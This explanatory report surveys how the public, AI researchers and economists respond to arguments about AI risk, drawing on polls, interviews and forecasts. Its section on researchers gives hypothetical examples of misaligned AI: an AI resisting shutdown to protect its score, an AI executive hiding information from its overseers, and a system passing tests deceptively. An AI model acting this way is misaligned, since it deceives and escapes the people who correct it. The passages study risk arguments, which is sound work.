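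Battiston and colleagues think that parties hold back on AI because the public is fairly moderate on it and nobody knows who the long-term winners and losers will be. The invented politician in the study belonged to no party, so participants had no group position to defend and the first premise of the identity argument didn't hold. The study therefore can't show how people respond to political arguments about AI once a leader they support has taken a side.

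American political leaders are divided over AI. President Trump has called warnings about it a "hoax", while Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed banning the development of superintelligence. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found that Republican local officials were already less supportive of AI regulation than Democratic ones in 2022 and 2023. It also cites research suggesting that people tend to follow their party's leaders on polarised issues and give less weight to the substance of the arguments.

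Among the public, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI in 2021 and 2023, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). That gap had closed by the time of the first survey in the table, from Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. The February figures come from Gottfried and colleagues. The September figures come from a Politico poll of 2,064 adults that divided people by their 2024 vote, described in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The October figures come from an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

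| Answer | Date | Democrats (September: Harris voters) | Republicans (September: Trump voters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | June 2025 | 51% | 50% |
| Not confident that US companies will develop and use AI responsibly | February 2026 | 65% | 53% |
| At least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | September 2026 | 70% | 60% |
| AI development should pause | September 2026 | 58% | 44% |
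| AI is bad for society | October 2026 | 63% | 47% |
| High risk of human extinction | October 2026 | 40% | 24% |
| High risk of greater economic inequality | October 2026 | 66% | 36% |

The parties' views clearly no longer match, though they are far from opposite. The questions differ too much for the table to show how fast the gap has grown. Most Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, and The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that the same share of Harris and Trump voters, 17%, thought AI would almost certainly destroy it. The two groups differed mainly in how many called the risk "significant" (26% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters).

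The widest gap in the table is on inequality, which the parties argued about long before chatbots. The pattern is similar for the environment, with about two-thirds of Democrats and four in ten Republicans highly concerned about AI's environmental impact in an Associated Press poll quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Some of the division over AI probably comes from these older disagreements.

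The partisan gap on extreme risks may also have reversed within the year. In a poll that ended in early March, 58% of Republicans were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans, compared with 52% of all voters, according to Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives*. Very conservative voters were the most concerned, at 63%. The change could come from the wording, since losing control is not the same as extinction. If the change is real, party leaders are a more likely cause than the arguments about risk, which were available to both sides throughout.

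Trust in the government changed with the president's party. In 2024, under President Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, under Trump, Gottfried and colleagues found that 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats felt this way. The shift could reflect group loyalty or a reasonable judgement by people who think their own party governs better.

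### Education and party together

None of this shows that education widens the party gap on AI. That would require comparing the gap between Democratic and Republican graduates with the gap between Democratic and Republican non-graduates, and the published results of these polls don't include that comparison. It would also require a large sample. Even if a poll of 2,000 people split into four groups of 500, the two gaps would have to differ by about 9 points to exceed the margin of error.

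The closest available evidence is about using AI. *The Politics of AI* analysed a Gallup panel of workers and found that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently at work in early 2026. The difference was no longer statistically significant after controls for education, and it reversed after further controls for occupation and industry. Democrats used AI more because of their qualifications and jobs, not their politics. A simple comparison of parties may therefore partly reflect differences in education.

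Navigator Research found that both college graduates and Republicans were among the groups most favourable to AI. Democrats in the Gallup panel tended to have the education associated with using AI, so their schooling may make them more favourable to it while their party affiliation makes them less so. A poll that reports only education or only party can hide part of the effect of the other.

If the identity argument is right, graduates should be the first to divide along party lines as the parties' positions on AI become better known. The same would follow from the Bayesian explanation if graduates follow the news more closely, so seeing graduates divide first would not settle which explanation is correct. In the September poll, about half of Americans thought AI leaders who warned that the technology could kill humanity believed what they were saying, while 26% thought the warnings were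 marketing. People who disagree about whether such warnings are sincere should respond differently to them, whatever their party.

### Abstract arguments and direct evidence

Some resistance comes from people's standards of evidence rather than their group identity. Many people give little weight to any abstract argument without direct data behind it, an outlook sometimes called epistemic conservatism. Arguments about superintelligence do badly by this standard because no superintelligence exists to test.

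Critics often complain that the risk arguments have too many steps. Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, has objected that doomsday scenarios need a long chain of events, any one of which might fail to happen. If an argument has five independent steps and each is 80% likely, the conclusion is only 33% likely, and at 50% per step it is 3% likely. People who accept the risk arguments can reply that the steps are not independent, or that several chains lead to the same disaster.

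Epistemic conservatives have a more general reason for doubt, which is that clever people can make a persuasive argument for almost any conclusion. This position is coherent, and it makes sense in subjects where experiments have often proved theorists wrong.

A lack of evidence does not settle what to do. A hiker with no data about a snow slope can decline to predict whether it will avalanche and still take another path. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, some experts said there was no good evidence that masks worked and did not recommend them. But a cheap precaution can be sensible before there is good evidence that it works.

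An epistemic conservative who really holds this standard should be equally unimpressed by abstract arguments for comforting conclusions, such as the claim that a superintelligent system would be wise enough to be kind. Someone who demands data only from pessimists is protecting a prior belief.

### Scepticism and denial

Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, offers a much less charitable account of people who reject the risk arguments. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, sorts them into six types:

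- people with no expertise in AI safety
- AI researchers whose expertise is in something other than safety
- professional sceptics, who question everything
- people who haven't read the literature
- people who have met only weak versions of the arguments
- people with a conflict of interest or a psychological bias

He defines AI risk denial as denial, dismissal or unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk. He applies the term to people who see no danger in existing systems, but accepts that "skepticism" is fairer for doubts about future superintelligence, where the evidence is weaker. He describes the sceptics as intelligent and ethical people who are making a great mistake.

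Yampolskiy's classification assumes its conclusion, since doubt is unwarranted only if the risk arguments are good, and that is the point in dispute. The consensus he appeals to is largely that of the AI safety community, and people who think the danger is serious are more likely to join that community. Climate scientists, by contrast, can point to measured temperatures as well as their own agreement. Yampolskiy's six types also omit anyone who has nothing to gain, has read the best arguments and finds them unconvincing.

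Conflicts of interest are a real problem, as Yampolskiy says, because AI companies and their employees would lose money if governments restricted development. But safety researchers' careers and funding also depend on AI risk being serious. Sceptics are also wrong to dismiss the warnings as religion or technophobia, two of the many insults Yampolskiy collects.

His list of objections is more useful than his list of people, because a reader can assess an objection without analyzing the person who raised it. He groups the objections under priorities, technical matters, AI safety, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. Some are about capabilities, such as the claim that AI can't come up with novel plans, and testing can help settle these. Others are about values, such as the view that smarter beings should be allowed to replace humans.

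### Reasons people gave for rejecting a warning

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* describes a survey of 1,101 Americans recruited online, 342 of whom disagreed with the statement and briefly explained why. Researchers sorted the explanations by theme, and one explanation could have several.

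| Theme | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will keep control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of causing harm | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

The statement's wording partly explains the most common answer. The statement mentioned pandemics and nuclear war, and many people replied that AI wasn't as bad as those. Some of them might have agreed that AI was dangerous if the statement hadn't included the comparison.

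Younger people were more likely than older people to put other priorities first (43.3% compared with 27.8%), and climate change came up often. That could reflect the politics of their age group or a considered view that climate change is more dangerous. Rethink Priorities treats the finding as exploratory.

Some specialists also objected to prioritizing extinction risk. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published by the machine-learning education group fast.ai, argued that other risks from AI were just as important and much more urgent. Many members of the public, by contrast, doubted that AI risks should be a priority at all.

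Rethink Priorities warns that stated reasons may be rationalisations. People often don't know why they hold a belief, and when asked they give a reason that sounds sensible. One respondent said that Siri couldn't even take dictation reliably. That may have been the source of the doubt, or just the first example that came to mind. A person can also have several reasons, so rebutting one may not change their mind.

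"Not yet" is the easiest of these reasons to check, because AI has improved a great deal since 2023. People who rejected the statement only because AI was too weak at the time should take the risk more seriously now. If researchers interviewed the same people again and heard a new objection instead, "not yet" was probably not the real reason they rejected the statement.

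## Machine-learning researchers and arguments about AI risk

Most machine-learning researchers think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, but their estimates of the chance run from almost zero to near certainty. Machine learning, the method behind chatbots, means training a program on data instead of writing out its rules. Researchers in the field can check technical claims that the public has to take on trust, but they still disagree about whether the risk arguments are any good. Interviewers have recorded how these researchers respond when someone explains a risk argument to them, which comes closer to measuring receptiveness than most polls of the public do.

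### The alignment problem and instrumental convergence

Researchers in these studies usually heard two arguments. One concerns the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting a system to pursue the goals its designers intended. Developers train a system to optimize a numerical score, which may leave out things people care about. The computer scientist Stuart Russell summarizes the problem as "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

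Suppose a company has an AI run a factory and scores it on profit. Each tonne of waste dumped in the river saves the factory $10 but does $30 of damage, which the score ignores. The AI gets the highest score by dumping as much as it physically can, even though each tonne leaves the owners, who care about the river, $20 worse off. A penalty for waste would fix this case, but the same thing can happen with anything else the score omits, and a more capable system would be better at finding the omissions.

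The other argument is instrumental convergence, the claim that almost any goal gives a system reasons to gain resources and avoid being shut down. Suppose a system scores 100 for finishing a project and nothing otherwise, and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off first. Its expected score is 90. If it can prevent the shutdown without losing points, its expected score rises to 100, whether the project is curing a disease or selling shoes.

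This reasoning assumes that a system plans ahead, understands that people can switch it off, and earns no credit in its score for letting them, but it doesn't assume a survival instinct. A researcher who doubts any of those conditions can understand the argument and still reject it.

### Gates's interviews in 2022

In February and March 2022, about nine months before ChatGPT came out, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates chose 92 of them from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the field's main conferences, and found the other five through recommendations. About 90% were men, roughly two-thirds worked only in universities, and 38 were PhD students.

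Gates asked the researchers to imagine an AI chief executive. In the first part, its owners tell it to maximise profit without exploiting people or running out of money, and those instructions are hard to put into mathematics. In the second part, the executive notices that its plans fail when people shut it down, so it leaves things out of a memo to the people who approve its plans. After each part, Gates asked whether the argument was valid. Both arguments ended with "and this is dangerous", so a researcher could accept the reasoning and still reject the whole argument because of that final claim.

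By the published count, 55 of the 95 who answered (58%) accepted the alignment argument, and 55 of 91 (60%) accepted instrumental convergence. These figures depend heavily on how Gates and a colleague coded the transcripts. They counted anyone who ever called an argument valid as accepting it, even if that person rejected it elsewhere in the conversation. Fifty-eight people rejected the alignment argument at some point, so at least 18 did both. If the coders had instead counted anyone who ever rejected an argument as rejecting it, at most 39% would have counted as accepting the alignment argument, and at most 44% instrumental convergence. One person did most of the coding, and nobody checked it systematically. It is safer to say that researchers were split, and that many were ambivalent, than that a majority agreed.

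Those who rejected the alignment argument commonly gave one of these reasons:

- developers will solve such problems in the normal course of their work
- people have conflicting goals too, and society copes
- testing will catch failures before release
- designers will choose a score that doesn't cause the problem
- alignment doesn't need to be perfect

The main objections to instrumental convergence were similar: nobody would design a score that created such incentives, and humans or other AI systems would keep watch. Most of these are predictions about what developers will do, so experience building systems is relevant to them. The objection about testing is weaker if instrumental convergence is correct, because a system with a reason to avoid shutdown also has a reason to pass its tests. Others disputed the problem's priority more than its existence. Seventeen people were more worried about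 misuse of AI, and 11 thought other large-scale risks were more dangerous.

Gates emailed 86 of the researchers five or six months later, and 82 replied. Just over half (42) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said it had led them to do something new at work. That is a lot for a single conversation, but there was no comparison group, and people may be generous to someone they have talked to for an hour. Gates also didn't ask which way their beliefs had moved. About 45% of those who had accepted the alignment argument reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of the rest, so some of the effect may have been interest rather than agreement. None of the 12 who did something new had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview.

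### Which researchers accepted the arguments

Sympathy varied by subfield, though some of the variation depended on how Gates's team assigned people to subfields. The team assigned people once based on what they said about their work and once based on their websites and Google Scholar profiles.

| Subfield | Rejected the alignment argument (own description) | Rejected it (online profile) |
|---|---|---|
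| Computer vision | 62% of 14 | 57% of 19 |
| Language processing | 57% of 13 | 58% of 11 |
| Deep learning | 55% of 10 | 35% of 25 |
| Theory | 44% of 16 | 56% of 16 |
| Reinforcement learning | 31% of 16 | 30% of 19 |
| Near-term safety | 17% of 6 | 18% of 17 |

Deep learning researchers look sceptical by one method and sympathetic by the other. The contrast between computer vision and reinforcement learning researchers is more consistent. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it, and researchers who use it may have seen systems earn the reward in unintended ways. Vision researchers were also the least likely to have heard of AI safety. The groups are so small that two or three people changing their answers would move a percentage by ten points or more.

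Researchers who thought AI would never be able to do all human jobs were less likely to accept the risk arguments, which makes sense, since both arguments are about very capable systems. Age made little difference, nor did whether they worked in a university or a company. Those who accepted both arguments tended to come from higher-ranked universities (a correlation of 0.37 among 67 people) and to have published more highly cited work. This is evidence against the view that only marginal researchers take the risk seriously. But Gates's team examined many correlations without correcting for how many it tested, so some of them probably arose by chance.

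Gates found that neither a researcher's timeline nor their sympathy for the arguments predicted whether the conversation would have a lasting effect on them. The best predictor was whether they said during the interview that they had changed their mind about something, which 24 of the 58 with a recorded answer did. Researchers who described their field as vision were somewhat more likely than others to say this, although they had been the most sceptical. This difference may also be due to chance, but it is a reason not to assume that a sceptical group is closed-minded.

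### What researchers liked to read

Gates and a colleague then ran a pilot study of introductory material on AI safety. They paid 28 authors of papers at major machine-learning conferences to rate several texts and a recorded talk from 1 to 7 on how much they liked each one, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was. Combining the three ratings gave this order:

1. a series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor
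2. Gates's own talk about the interviews, and an essay by Sam Bowman, a language-processing researcher
3. pieces by Stuart Russell and by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI
4. an essay by Ajeya Cotra, who studied AI risk at a philanthropic foundation
5. a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith

The researchers preferred technical texts written by and for people in their field. In their comments they asked for empirical evidence and complained about philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear. Much of this is caution about accepting new claims.

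The study can't show whether Carlsmith's case would be well received if Steinhardt presented it, because the texts differed in their claims as well as their presentation. Steinhardt mostly argues that AI systems gain qualitatively new abilities as they grow, and he says little about catastrophe until the last of his four posts. Carlsmith argues at length that AI could seek power and end human control. The researchers may have preferred the less alarming conclusion. They also knew who had written each piece, so some of the ranking could reflect the authors' standing in the field.

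These ratings don't measure persuasion either. A reader can enjoy an essay without changing their beliefs, or dislike one that leaves them worried. Paying participants helps attract people with no special interest in the subject, but it doesn't make them read carefully, and nobody checked whether they had watched all 48 minutes of the talk. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an average from 28 people would have a margin of error of about 0.6 points, which could change the order of texts with similar scores.

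### Does unfamiliarity explain scepticism?

One explanation for the split is that many researchers have never properly encountered the arguments. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts to find out how well they knew the ideas. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, and roughly 10% of those invited took part.

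| Concept | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 33% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (having AI pursue what people would want if they were wiser) | 77% |
| Logistic regression (a basic statistical method) | 2% |
| Markov random fields (a more specialised one) | 41% |

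Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the results, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Many were unfamiliar with the concept, but fewer than the abstract suggests.

Experts who knew AI safety concepts tended to be more concerned. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. Field describes two groups of experts. One sees AI as a controllable tool, thinks the risks are overstated and knows less of the safety literature. The other expects AI to act as an agent with drives of its own. Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

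The link is weak, however. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Much of that could come from the few safety researchers in the sample, most of whom had been on the same fellowship as Field. They made up 9% of respondents and scored 1.57 out of 5 on that belief, compared with 3.27 for academics. If they also scored two points higher on familiarity (standard deviation 1.3), and familiarity were unrelated to concern among everyone else, they alone would produce a correlation of about −0.19.

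Experts can also accept an idea while barely knowing the term for it. About half (51%) agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. Since 63% barely knew the term, at least 14% of the experts must be in both groups.

Concern could also come first and lead people to the literature, a kind of selection that is easy to see outside the profession. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to an event at Harvard University put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at around 50% before it began. The median among AI researchers answering a similar question in 2023 was 5%. In February 2026, 59 leading figures in AI safety and related fields gave a median of 25% for outcomes before 2100. If concern simply grew with knowledge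 of the literature, those specialists would have been more worried than the Harvard audience.

Gates's interviews allow a better test, because everyone heard the arguments explained. About 57 of the researchers had never heard of AI alignment. Thirty of them, or 53%, accepted the argument, compared with about 64% of those who had heard of it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. So some researchers who haven't heard the argument would accept it if someone explained it to them, though nearly half of this group did not.

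The largest survey also gives some evidence that unfamiliarity is not the main source of scepticism. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median estimate of 5% for the risk of extinction or something similar, the same as the whole sample. Those who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher answers. The medians could hide real differences, because many people choose round numbers like 5%.

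Field also tried changing experts' minds. Each expert was randomly assigned one of four short excerpts and rated nine statements before and after reading it. Three of the excerpts were warnings: one by Russell, one by the technologist Bill Joy, and one from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid forecast of rapid progress. The fourth was from a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Readers found Russell's the most convincing. Concern rose slightly overall, but not by enough to rule out chance, and no excerpt clearly raised it more than the others.

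Field takes this as a sign that the two worldviews are robust and that people may be defensive. A simpler explanation is that the study was too small. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text, and they spent a few minutes on it. Some also had substantive objections. One objected to extrapolating from a graph, pointing out that Moore's law, the long trend towards smaller transistors, would eventually require impossibly small ones. A reader who finds this a good reason to doubt a forecast should not change their mind much.

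### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts asked many of the same questions in its 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. Each survey reached different people, so the results show changes in the field's opinion and not in any individual's.

| Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society should prioritise AI safety research more | 49% | 68% | 70% |
| Median chance of an extremely good long-run outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
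| Median chance of an extremely bad one, such as extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance | not reported | 48% | 38% |
| Year by which machines have a 50% chance of beating humans at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

Support for safety research rose before ChatGPT, and may have risen well before it. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, found 68% support among 524 researchers in 2019, though they defined safety more broadly.

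Between 2022 and 2023, the researchers' timelines shortened by 13 years, yet they became less likely to expect disaster. Grace and colleagues invited authors from six venues in 2023 instead of two, but this probably doesn't explain the change, since authors from the original two venues gave similar answers to the rest. A year of surprising progress seems to have persuaded many researchers that AI was moving faster, but not that it was more dangerous. Seniority had little effect on their estimates of the danger.

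The surveys also included direct questions about Russell's version of the alignment argument. In 2023, 54% of respondents called the problem it describes very important or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today. Researchers were also doubtful about one conclusion of instrumental convergence. Of 11 traits that some leading AI systems might have by 2043, taking actions to gain power was the only one with a median rating below an even chance.

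In 2023, 55% of the researchers surveyed said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of the technology, either almost entirely or to a large extent. In *What do ML researchers think you are wrong about?*, Grace (2017) sorted the misunderstandings that researchers had described in 2016. A common view was that AI succeeded only on narrow, well-specified problems and that nobody knew how to make it general. Grace, who leads the surveys, tentatively concluded that general AI was further off than she had thought.

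Deferring to specialists was reasonable, but it probably moved her views in the wrong direction. Even in 2023, researchers expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it solved a long-standing mathematical problem. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (L.A. Times, 2026) reports that by September 2026 people were already using AI to answer mathematical questions that had been open for decades.

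### Objections to the surveys

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 AI Impacts survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. Some required respondents to assume that machines would eventually outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He also doubted that survey respondents were doing careful risk analysis. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who did take part, regretted it because the questions about extinction did not specify how it would happen. Others pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from funders worried about existential risk and had not invited authors from the main conferences on AI ethics.

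Dietterich is right about the assumption, but it doesn't explain the result, because only the question about good and bad long-run outcomes included it. The researchers also each answered one of three questions about extinction or severe disempowerment that did not include the assumption, and the median answers were 5%, 10% and 5%.

Those three answers are also inconsistent. The question with the 10% median asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans failing to control AI, while one of the questions with a 5% median asked about extinction or disempowerment from AI advances of any kind. The first event is a special case of the second, so it can't be more likely, but the group asked about it gave the higher median. Timelines also shifted with the wording. When respondents gave the year by which machines would have a given chance of outperforming humans at every task, the 50% date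 was 17 years away. When they gave the chance by a given year, it was 34 years away. These figures are better evidence that researchers take the risk seriously than of how large the risk is.

AI Impacts replied to its critics in October 2025 that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that half the respondents considered everyday harms such as misinformation before they saw any mention of extinction, and that 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it. Grace also argued that uncertain guesses are informative because they refute the old assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried. On the funding, she told Scientific American that she had written one of the best pieces on why AI might not cause human extinction.

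The high completion rate does not reveal the views of the 85% of researchers who never replied, and Dietterich shows that some stayed away because of their opinions. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. This would be a minority view among everyone invited if fewer than about 49% of non-respondents shared it. A nine-point gap between respondents and non-respondents is possible, so it is less certain that most researchers hold this view than that a great many do. AI Impacts also concedes that it is unclear how many respondents had literal extinction in mind, since the questions also covered permanent disempowerment.

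### Researchers' views in 2025 and 2026

AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024 but had not published the results when it replied to its critics. More recent evidence comes from smaller studies, such as *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), for which Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The fear is that AI systems will speed up their own improvement out of public view.

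University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading AI companies. Company staff see new systems before outsiders do, so they may have better evidence. They may also have joined because they already expected rapid progress, and they have a financial stake in it.

The newest survey is an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the technology news site Cybernews. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll, says that 64% found it very or somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, while only 8% found it not at all plausible. Nearly half still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, while 29% expected it to be bad. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears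 to cover the same poll, reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% preferred slower progress and 39% preferred faster progress.

The size of this apparently large shift is uncertain because the polls asked different questions, and a sample of 103 has a margin of error of about 10 points even if it is random. The polls also don't show what changed people's minds. Researchers may have found the old arguments more convincing, or they may have responded to new capabilities in AI systems.

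People with similar expertise still disagree about AI risk. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* contrasted his view with that of Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, who objected that such claims need to be falsifiable.

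Some of the remaining disagreement is about subjects outside machine learning. In one scenario, an AI system designs a lethal virus and then tricks people into making it, or makes it in an automated laboratory. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor who also has a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News that this would probably fail, because assembling a virus depends on getting the sequence, temperature and order of steps right. A researcher who knows how language models work has no special authority on that point and may have to rely on a biologist's judgment.

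## Economists, AI specialists and forecasters

The effect of AI on the economy is another subject on which machine-learning researchers have no special authority. Economists study how new technologies spread and affect growth and jobs, and many of them expect less from AI than the people who build it do. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes Ben Casselman of the New York Times, who wrote that economists had often discussed AI "with a skepticism bordering on dismissiveness". Most economists, however, don't doubt that AI will become very capable.

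### Forecasts from each group

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public between October 2025 and February 2026 for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. The AI experts were 27 people from AI companies and 25 policy researchers. The survey took eight hours on average, and the researchers paid participants.

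Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow progress:** AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate progress:** AI can do almost all the freelance software jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people.
- **Rapid progress:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, including writing books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.

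AI counted as having an ability once it was as cheap and reliable as a person, even if nobody was using it for that purpose yet. Respondents gave each scenario a probability, then forecast the American economy both according to their actual beliefs and under each scenario. The table gives medians, except in the first row, which gives averages from the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, also called *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Growth means the yearly increase in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces. Labour-force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, about 62% in early 2026.

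| Forecast | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030 | 61% | 62% | 55% | 59% |
| Chance of rapid progress by 2030 | 10% | 15% | 10% | 19% |
| Growth in the late 2020s | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Growth in the late 2020s if progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Growth in the late 2040s | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
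| Growth in the late 2040s if progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Labour-force participation in 2050 | 58.3% | 60.0% | 58.2% | 60.0% |
| Labour-force participation in 2050 if progress is rapid | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |

Economists and AI experts gave almost the same odds of moderate or rapid progress, but they disagreed about the long-run effects of very capable AI. An economy growing at 3.5% a year doubles in 20 years, while one growing at 5.3% nearly triples in that time.

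Forecasts varied within each group, which the medians don't show. Assuming rapid AI progress, the lowest quarter of AI experts expected growth of 3.1% or less in the late 2040s, much like the lowest quarter of economists (3.0% or less). But the highest quarter of AI experts expected at least 10%, compared with at least 4.5% for economists. The difference between the fields comes largely from AI experts who expect unprecedented growth.

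Economists expected rapid AI progress to have substantial effects. The 3.5% growth they forecast is close to the average during the post-war boom, and the 55% labour force participation rate would be lower than any that most workers can remember. Even with slow progress, they expected participation to fall to 59.2%, partly because the population is ageing. The further drop of 4.2 points under rapid progress amounts to about 10 million people out of work because of AI.

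A separate panel, which answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026, allows a cleaner comparison of fields because it included 54 economists and 51 computer scientists. The computer scientists thought rapid progress slightly less likely than the economists did (15% against 20%). But if it happened, they expected larger economic effects: growth of 5.5% in the late 2040s, compared with the economists' 4.0%, and participation of 50%, compared with 55%. A poll about capability alone would therefore have made the economists seem more convinced of AI progress, though these gaps are uncertain with only about 50 people in each group.

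The economists on this panel also considered rapid progress twice as likely as economists in the main survey did, but both groups expected overall growth of 2.5% in the late 2020s. Karger and colleagues think some of the difference in probabilities could be due to timing, since the main survey began four months earlier. But the panel consisted of different people, so we can't tell from the comparison whether anyone changed their mind.

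Groups with similar forecasts can also disagree about policy. The public expected slightly less damage to employment than economists did, but 57% of the public supported a government job guarantee, compared with 14% of economists.

The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, and about 3% completed the survey. Only two of the 69 economists came from the researchers' list of well-known economists, such as Nobel laureates. Bayesian Investor, a blogger and superforecaster who took part, wonders in *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026) whether the AI company staff who responded were the ones who expected the least impact and so had time to spare. That is a guess, but the low response rate makes it hard to rule out.

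### Capability multiplied by effect

An invented example shows how people can agree about capability and still be far apart. An economist and an engineer both give a 60% chance that AI will surpass people at most tasks by 2035. The economist thinks that if this happens, there is a 10% chance that growth will exceed 10% a year. The engineer puts that chance at 70%. If such growth is impossible without very capable AI, each can multiply the two numbers:

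- economist: 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, or 6%
- engineer: 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, or 42%

Better evidence of AI capability would move the economist and the engineer further apart. Suppose a new system convinces both that AI is certain to surpass people at most tasks. The economist's estimate rises from 6% to 10% and the engineer's from 42% to 70%, so the gap widens from 36 percentage points to 60. The economist has fully accepted the capability claim, but would look stubborn to anyone who asked only about growth.

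Karger and colleagues checked whether real disagreement looks like this. They used variance, which measures how spread out a set of numbers is by averaging the squared distances from the mean. Their method has four steps:

1. Each person gave a low, a middle and a high forecast, both overall and for rapid progress. The researchers fitted a curve to each set, showing how likely that person thought each growth rate was. From the two curves they worked out what the person must expect if progress is not rapid.
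2. They pooled everyone's curves. This is like drawing a scenario at random, then a person, then a growth rate from that person's curve for that scenario.
3. They divided the variance of the pool into a part between the scenarios, which exists because average growth differs between them, and a part within the scenarios.
4. They divided each part again, into individuals' own uncertainty and disagreement between individuals.

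To illustrate the method, they also made up two forecasters who have similar views of what rapid progress would do, but one gives it a 40% chance and the other 10%.

| Source of variance in growth forecasts for 2030 | Economists | Made-up pair |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about growth in a given scenario | 78.7% | 7.8% |
| Disagreement about growth in a given scenario | 16.1% | 3.1% |
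| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 78% |
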